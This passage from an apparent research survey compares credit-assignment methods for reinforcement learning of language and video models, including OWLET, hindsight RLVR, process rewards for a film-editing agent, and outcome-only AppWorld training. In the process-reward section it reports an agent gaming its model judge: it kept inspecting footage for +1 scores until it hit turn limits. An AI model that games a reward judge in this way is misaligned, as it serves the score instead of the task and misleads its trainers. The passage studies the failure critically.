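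OWLET turns this difference into token credit. Let $\ell_t$ be the teacher's log-probability for token $t$ minus the student's. The method limits $\ell_t$ to between $-\log 5$ and $\log 5$, giving $z_t$, and subtracts the answer's average, $\mu$:

$$\tilde A_t = \begin{cases} A\,\exp(z_t - \mu) & \text{if } A > 0 \\ A & \text{if } A \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Here is the calculation for three tokens from a correct answer, treating them as the whole answer for simplicity:

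| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Ratio | Weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1:40" | 30% | 60% | 2 | 1.0 | +1.29 |
| "three" | 20% | 80% | 4 | 2.0 | +2.58 |
| Comma | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.5 | +0.65 |

Subtracting the average log-ratio is the same as dividing each ratio by the geometric mean, which is 2 here. The teacher doubles the probability of the time "1:40", but this adds no weight because a ratio of 2 is only average for this answer.

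OWLET gives these tokens a total credit of 4.52, which is 17% more than the 3.87 GRPO would give them. The total rises whenever the ratios differ, because the average weight is the arithmetic mean of the ratios divided by their geometric mean, which is then greater than 1. If four tokens in a 40-token answer have a ratio of 5 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the total rises by 19%. Because $z_t$ is limited, the total can at most roughly triple.

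OWLET therefore increases the total weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones, especially when the two views disagree sharply on a few tokens. PGPO, PEAR and OVC avoid this by rescaling their weights to average 1. Lv and colleagues don't test a rescaled version of OWLET, so part of its gain may come from reinforcing correct answers more strongly rather than from dividing credit better.

OWLET gives every token in a wrong answer the same penalty, because applying its weighting formula there would increase the penalty on accurate observations, as visual weights do. RLSD avoids this problem by inverting the ratio. Under OWLET, a correct "1:40" in a wrong answer still gets the same −0.77 as the miscount.

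### How much the credit adds

OWLET's second component, state alignment, makes the student's internal state at the end of a correct answer more like the teacher's. It can provide a signal even when all eight answers are correct and the advantages are zero.

Lv and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3.5 and tested them on five video benchmarks. OPSD used the same teacher frames as OWLET. The average scores with 64 frames were:

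| Training | 0.8B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 53.0 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| GRPO | 43.4 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 60.2 |
| OPSD | 43.5 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 60.2 |
| OWLET | 46.9 | 58.2 | 59.8 | 64.5 |

OWLET beat GRPO by 3.5 to 4.3 points, with no sign of the lead shrinking in larger models. Its advantage over OPSD shows that the results depend on how training uses the better frames, as well as on access to them. Of three other imitation schemes, the best gradually phased out the teacher in favour of GRPO and reached 56.3% with the 9-billion-parameter model.

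For that model, credit redistribution without state alignment scored 58.7%, which accounts for 3.2 points of the 4.3-point lead over GRPO. Adding state alignment contributed the other 1.1 points. Training took 3.7% longer than with GRPO, not counting the time spent finding the relevant frames beforehand.

The redistribution applied to fewer rollouts as training progressed. In the first quarter of the run, 28.5% of rollouts had a positive advantage. In the last quarter, only 4.7% did, and 93.1% had an advantage of zero. Most of the redistribution's effect must therefore have come early.

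### When a likelier token deserves no extra credit

The teacher depends on the relevant frames being found. Lv and colleagues' training set, Video-Evidence-96K, contains 95,705 questions about 21,832 videos. For each question, they used an automatic tool to rank up to 512 frames of the video by relevance. They manually checked 300 annotations and accepted 275. If the tool misses the moment when the third egg goes in, the teacher may support the miscount. The verifier limits the effect of such errors, because only correct answers get the new weights.

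The teacher may also see things that the student can't. Suppose the student's frames show two eggs, and the student describes two but guesses "three". A teacher whose frames show all three eggs lowers the credit for the description and raises it for the guess. The student then learns to answer "three" from frames that show only two. *Video-OPSD* avoids this mismatch by giving the student all of the teacher's frames.

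A token that the teacher finds more likely may not have caused the success, even when the student can see the evidence. If the close-ups show the bowl more clearly, the word "red" may get a weight of 2 in correct answers, although the colour has no bearing on the eggs, while its weight stays at 1 in wrong answers. On average the word gets +0.48, about as much as GRPO gives the sentence that correctly places the flour (+0.46). The ideal teacher would give "red" a ratio of 1 because it conditions on success, whereas OWLET's teacher conditions only on the frames. Rewarding "red" may still improve the model's descriptions, but this is closer to imitation than to credit assignment.

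The comparison also becomes harder to interpret during training. OWLET's teacher keeps the starting model's weights, so the difference in probabilities soon reflects what the student has learned as well as which frames it sees. However, a teacher whose weights slowly followed the student's did worse, averaging 58.6% instead of 59.8%.

The results are limited evidence about long reasoning because many responses were short. In the last ten steps of the 9-billion-parameter run, 64% of the responses contained nothing but an option letter after the word "Answer". OWLET's weights may have encouraged this, because they were often high for answer tokens and low for connecting words. But a similar run with Qwen3-VL-8B produced no such responses in its last ten steps. With the thinking version of that model, whose responses averaged 135 tokens, OWLET still beat GRPO by 2.7 points with 64 frames.

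### Using the rest of the answer as hindsight

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, take the privileged information from the student's own answer. After the model finishes, a frozen copy predicts each token twice, once from the preceding text alone and once with the rest of the answer and the verifier's result as well. If these predictions are $p_t$ and $q_t$, the token's advantage is

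$$A_t = (R - b)\,\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(p_t, q_t)}{\log 2}$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and dividing it by $\log 2$ gives a weight between 0 and 1. The baseline $b$ is the average reward of all earlier rollouts, so the method needs only one rollout per question and avoids the problem of a group whose rewards are all equal. If $b$ is 0.4, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.6 and a wrong one has −0.4, before token weighting.

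Chen and colleagues compared the method with GRPO using eight rollouts per question. For an 8-billion-parameter text model, the same number of training steps took less time on all three types of task:

| Task | Speed relative to GRPO | GRPO's best score | Best score with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.21× | 63.1 | 65.7 |
| Code | 1.46× | 40.7 | 38.9 |
| ALFWorld | 2.30× | 65.3 | 62.5 |

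On ALFWorld, 49% of GRPO's logged gradients were zero, compared with none of the new method's. But the new method uses one baseline for all questions, so a correct answer to an easy question starts with as much credit as a correct answer to a hard one.

The experiments don't include a version with equal weights, so they show that a single rollout can be enough but not that hindsight identifies the important tokens. Like visual dependency, the divergence also has no sign, so it can concentrate the penalty for a wrong answer on an accurate statement. And a token can become predictable in hindsight because the answer repeats it. If the model writes "1:40" and later refers to "the eggs after 1:40", the first mention may get a large weight whether or not it helped.

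## Testing whether finer credit works

Most of the evidence for finer credit comes from researchers comparing their own method with GRPO on tasks they chose. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* makes a broader comparison, testing credit by trajectory, turn and token on the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the same set of tasks.

The tasks come from editing film trailers. The researchers built 797 of them from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept 81 tasks from six of the films for validation. The agent runs commands, looks at frames, measures sound and finally delivers a file. There are four types of task:

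| Task | What the agent does | Source of the score | Turns before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the shots that fit a written description | Overlap with the real trailer's shots | 22 |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled shots in order | Agreement with the real order | 15 |
| Rough Cut | Chooses where each shot starts and ends | A timing rule (40%) and mainly a model judge (60%) | 22 |
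| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions | A model judge | 87 |

For credit by trajectory, the researchers used GRPO with an outcome reward and eight rollouts per task. For credit by turn, they added a process reward from another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which judged each turn three times as −1, 0 or +1. With $r_{i,t}$ for the average judgment of turn $t$ in rollout $i$, every token in the turn gets

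$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at the same turn number across the group. One version kept $\lambda$ at 0.5. The other lowered it from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

For credit by token, the researchers used self-distillation, in which the model imitates a better-informed copy of itself. The copy saw either reference answers or a suggested next action for every turn. These are the validation scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

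| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Decaying process reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 |
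| Self-distillation, suggested actions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

The decaying process reward had the best overall score, but nearly nine tenths of its lead over the outcome reward came from Fine Cut. On the other three tasks, it averaged 0.568 and the outcome reward averaged 0.559. The fixed process reward did worse than the outcome reward on every task except Fine Cut. Its score on Content Selection, 0.482, was about what an agent would get by selecting every candidate shot (0.478).

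Self-distillation had no outcome reward and only one rollout per task, so its results are weak evidence about token-level credit in general. When the teacher copy of the model was given suggested actions, the student's reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, and in a third of its rollouts it never looked at an image. A likely explanation is that the teacher didn't need to reason because it already had the next action, and the student learned to skip reasoning even though it had no suggestion.

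### How the process reward went wrong

With $\lambda$ fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. In validation, 44.1% of rollouts reached a limit on turns or tokens before the agent finished, compared with 0.3% with the outcome reward alone. The agent made 166 tool calls per rollout instead of 52.

The judge's instructions probably contributed to this. Finding new evidence earned +1, but a routine file operation earned 0, and a valid output file alone earned no credit. Suppose that at turn 30, six of eight rollouts inspect more footage and earn +1, while the other two write out their final selection and earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the process reward adds 0.27 to the advantage of each inspecting turn and subtracts 0.81 from that of each finishing turn. Training then discourages the finishing turn unless its rollout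 has an outcome advantage above 0.81.

Lowering $\lambda$ to zero cut the share of truncated rollouts to 6.2%. The agent still looked at 130 images per rollout, compared with 84 under the outcome reward alone. The process reward may therefore have worked as a warm-up, getting the agent to inspect more footage before the outcome reward took over. That benefit wouldn't require accurate credit for individual turns. The study didn't test giving every turn in a rollout the rollout's average process score, which would keep the judge's information and remove only the division between turns.

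The researchers suggest that Fine Cut benefits because its rollouts mix good and bad turns. With $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the numbers of turns that the judge marked as positive and negative, they measure mixing as

$$\frac{2\min(n_+, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

which is 0 when all the marked turns agree and 1 when they split evenly. Before training, Fine Cut averaged 0.65 and the other tasks 0.30 to 0.39. More mixing should make GRPO's equal credit less accurate. But Fine Cut also has the longest rollouts and the only score that comes entirely from a judge, and four tasks are too few to separate these explanations. The labels also come from the judge whose scores the agent learned to exploit.

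The size of the Fine Cut gain is also uncertain. It was measured on 26 validation tasks scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The process judge is a different Gemini model, and the two may share preferences that the agent learned to satisfy.

The researchers trained each version only once. They evaluated every task four times, which averages out luck in evaluation but not in training. The decaying version also continued from the fixed version's checkpoint at update 20, and the researchers chose its decay schedule after seeing the fixed version's training curves. A developer with a new task wouldn't know in advance when to remove the process reward.

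### The case for outcome rewards alone

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that outcome rewards seem inadequate on long tasks mainly because training involves too little exploration. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 text model on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday applications. The model's rollouts averaged 42.5 turns and 11,000 tokens. Each rollout earned a reward of 1 if the result passed every test and 0 otherwise.

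The starting point is advantage collapse, in which a group of rollouts gives no training signal because they all succeed or all fail. If the model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures 34% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 32. Larger groups also depend less on one lucky rollout. Among groups with a signal, the share containing exactly one success falls from 83% with eight rollouts to 40% with 32.

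Pu and colleagues also want to stop the model from narrowing its behaviour as it trains repeatedly on the same 90 tasks. They make one update per batch, add a small penalty for moving away from the original model, and give every token equal weight regardless of the rollout's length.

The model's success rate on the standard test rose from 22.8% to 79.5%, and to 83.2% when the model was allowed more turns and tokens. The version submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9%. Earlier methods with finer credit had reached at most 72.6%, though with an older model. A similar recipe raised Qwen3.5-9B from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

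Pu and colleagues then changed one part of the AppWorld recipe at a time:

| Change | Effect on success rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch instead of one | −17.4 |
| Groups of eight instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 |
| No tasks from the hardest level | −6.0 |
| Averaging within each rollout first | −5.4 |
| A reward for the fraction of tests passed | −1.8 |

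Some of these effects are several times as large as the gains most papers report for finer credit. Many of those papers use groups of eight, so GRPO with larger groups might achieve part of the same gain.

The last row doesn't test finer credit, because the fraction of tests passed is still an outcome reward shared by every token in the rollout. Pu and colleagues didn't add credit for steps or turns to their recipe. Their results are good evidence that outcome rewards can work over dozens of turns, but they don't rule out a benefit from finer credit.

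The comparison of group sizes is also flawed, because the runs with groups of eight used a quarter as many rollouts in total. Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal computation the most important open check on their main claim. They also trained each version only once.

Pu and colleagues' approach takes a lot of compute. Their main run used 259,200 rollouts, while GRPO on the video-editing tasks used about 6,400, so the video-editing study doesn't test whether wider exploration would have been enough for Fine Cut. Rollouts that process video would also take more compute. Pu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that a program can check, and Fine Cut has no automatic test of success. Their rollouts are also short by the standards of tool-using agents.

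Errors in the outcome reward can matter more than how training divides it. Similar runs stalled at a success rate of about 47% before Pu and colleagues fixed faults in the AppWorld server that silently corrupted sessions. Comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% after the fix.

### Defining the correct credit

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a method gave the right steps credit. Zhang proposes a definition that researchers can test. Restore the exact state before an action, then compare what follows from the action the model took with what follows from an alternative:

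$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid z\big]$$

Here $z$ is the restored state, $a$ is the original action and $a'$ is the alternative. $R(\tau^{a})$ is the reward when the rollout continues from $a$. If both branches use the same model, limits and verifier, and both actions are possible from $z$, the average difference in reward over repeated trials is an unbiased estimate of the credit.

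A step's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with, so any claim about credit needs to specify that alternative. In the egg example, placing the flour correctly has a credit of 0.45 compared with placing it wrongly (success rates of 60% and 15%). Compared with a random draw from the model, its credit is only 0.225, which is the ordinary advantage.

Restoring the state matters because a text record may be consistent with opposite credits. Zhang proves this with two imaginary worlds that produce identical records. To make the example concrete, suppose an agent operates a website that shows page A or page B with equal probability. The agent sees the page, but the log keeps only the text of its actions. It clicks the upper button on page A and the lower button on page B, and it always succeeds. The buttons could work in either of these ways:

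| | Page A, upper | Page A, lower | Page B, upper | Page B, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| World 2 | Works | Works | Fails | Works |

In world 1, the upper button always works and the lower one works half the time, so choosing the upper button has a credit of +0.5. In world 2, the credit is −0.5. The logs are the same in both worlds, with half the rollouts using each button and all of them succeeding, so more logs or a better statistical method wouldn't distinguish the two. Saving the screenshots wouldn't be enough either, because the agent never tries the other button on either page, so someone has to restore a page and click the other button.

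This is a smaller problem for a question about a fixed set of frames, because the frames, the question and the text so far make up nearly the whole state. Sampling continuations, as VinePPO and ProcessThinker do, therefore comes close to Zhang's definition. Methods such as TAPO and ICA compare calls or pages across different rollouts without restoring anything, so they must also assume that the rollouts didn't differ in other ways that affected success.

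Researchers could use continuations to check scores from judges, value networks and process reward models on a small sample of steps. When success rates are near 50%, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 200 continuations on each side of the comparison. That is feasible for an audit of a few dozen steps, but far too many to run for every step in training.

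### Noise from resuming a rollout

Continuations have their own technical flaw. To resume a rollout, most software processes the existing text all at once, although the model originally generated it one token at a time. The two procedures add numbers in a different order, so the rounding differs slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model generates next and everything that follows.

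Matteson (2026) measured the effect on grade-school mathematics problems in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*. The main test used tokens where the model had nearly chosen a different token. For each one, Matteson sampled four continuations from the original token and four from the best alternative. The token's credit was the difference in success rate. Matteson estimated it three times with the same random seeds, twice from the same stored internal state and once by feeding the text back in.

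Feeding the text back changed the sign of the credit in 33.8% of cases, while repeating the first procedure changed it in 15.1%. These figures count changes to or from zero and exclude tokens whose credit was zero every time. Across six configurations and three models, feeding the text back added 14 to 28 percentage points to the rate of disagreement. Full reversals between positive and negative were much rarer, at most 6.2%. When Matteson used software that always adds the numbers in the same order, all the disagreement disappeared.

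Those percentages overstate the problem for training. The errors showed no detectable bias, so they should average out over many tokens, as should the larger noise from sampling only a few continuations. They matter more when a study uses continuations to identify the critical tokens in an answer.

Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction and measured the overlap between two procedures as the number of tokens both selected divided by the number either selected. In the main test, the overlap was 0.68 between the stored state and the text, and 0.84 between two runs from the stored state. With 16 continuations instead of four, these figures rose to 0.90 and 0.96. A study that identifies critical tokens from a few continuations should therefore measure them twice and report how often the results disagree.

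For agents, feeding back the text leaves out even more, since it doesn't restore a web page or a half-edited video. Zhang recommends that studies state whether they restored the text, the model's internal state or the whole environment.

### Controls that isolate the credit

Even without measuring credit directly, researchers can test whether a better score came from dividing credit more accurately. A new method often brings extra information, more computation or stronger updates as well. Four kinds of control help to separate these effects:

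| Control | What it tests | Methods tested this way |
|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled weights | Whether the choice of tokens matters | VPPO, OVC, CreditFilter |
| The same scores without the finer division | Whether the gain comes only from extra information | VIDEOP2R, VeriGate |
| Equal time, rollouts or training tokens | Whether the gain comes from more computation | VPPO, CRPO, CreditFilter |
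| Several training runs | Whether the gain could be luck | FrameGRPO, CreditFilter, SRPO, Self-Credit |

CreditFilter has the most complete set of tests, but its experiments cover only text mathematics. Shuffling the weights among tokens, as in the OVC experiments, is especially informative because it keeps the same weights and changes only which tokens receive them.

Equal credit also needs to be among the alternatives. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, compared ways of weighting tokens when training updates only a small set of added weights, known as an adapter. The proposed method, ARCA, gives more credit to tokens where the adapter changes the model's internal state most. Each version used the same number of rollouts and the same total weight per answer. These are the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems:

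| Token weights based on | Accuracy | At least one of four answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | 62.0 | 67.5 |
| Drop in uncertainty after the token | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Change in internal state (ARCA) | 59.0 | 68.0 |
| Change in the token's probability | 56.5 | 67.0 |
| How unlikely the token was | 52.0 | 65.0 |

None of the weightings improves on the first row's accuracy on a single attempt. Without that row, ARCA would look like an improvement of 2.5 to 7 points over two other methods. The top three are too close to rank, because the test had only 200 problems, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Lafuente-Mercado trained each version once.

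In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided tokens into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether the model was more or less uncertain than average. They then trained a separate mathematics model on each group. This test can show which tokens contribute to learning without first deciding how much credit each one deserves.

On correct answers, training on the confident tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average test accuracy as training on the uncertain ones. On wrong answers, the uncertain tokens again led to faster learning, by a factor of about 1.5.

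The researchers explain this with a limit from information theory. If $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at token $t$, then

$$I(y_t; R \mid s_t) \le H_t$$

where the left side is how much the token can reveal, on average, about the final reward. When the model chooses evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. When it gives one of them a probability of 98%, the entropy is only 0.10, so the choice can't carry much information about success.

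This is only an upper bound, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of information from the effect of update size. With the same advantage, an uncertain token's probability moves further than that of a token the model was nearly sure of, which could explain part of the faster learning.

Repeated training is probably the control that most often determines whether a small gain is believable. Across FrameGRPO's three seeds, the gain over GRPO on VSI-Bench had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If other methods vary as much, it would take about eight pairs of runs for a true gain of one point to be two standard errors above zero. Many of the differences between credit methods are about one point. Zhang found repeated training in only ten of 42 papers on credit assignment (one of 15 on reasoning and nine of 27 on agents). The papers were not a random sample, so the rate in the whole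 field may differ.

Comparing methods at equal computation matters most when one of them samples continuations. Zhang found no paper that systematically tests whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for more rollouts or for finer credit, but expects finer credit to become relatively more useful as trajectories get longer. A direct test would compare 32 ordinary rollouts with eight rollouts plus continuations that use as much computation as 24 more rollouts, and repeat this at several trajectory lengths.

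### What large developers have disclosed

Published reports from large developers do not show which credit scheme works best for multimodal models. The Qwen team's Qwen3-VL report describes the rewards and questions used in training, and *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO with GRPO on text-based mathematics problems.

Not all large models are trained with GRPO. Pu and colleagues note that PPO and related methods remain in use for large agentic models, and cite GLM-4.5 as an example. PPO can assign different advantages to different tokens, so some developers may already be using token-level credit at a larger scale than academic comparisons have reached. For a controlled comparison at that scale, a developer would have to train the same multimodal model under both schemes with equal computation and publish both results.
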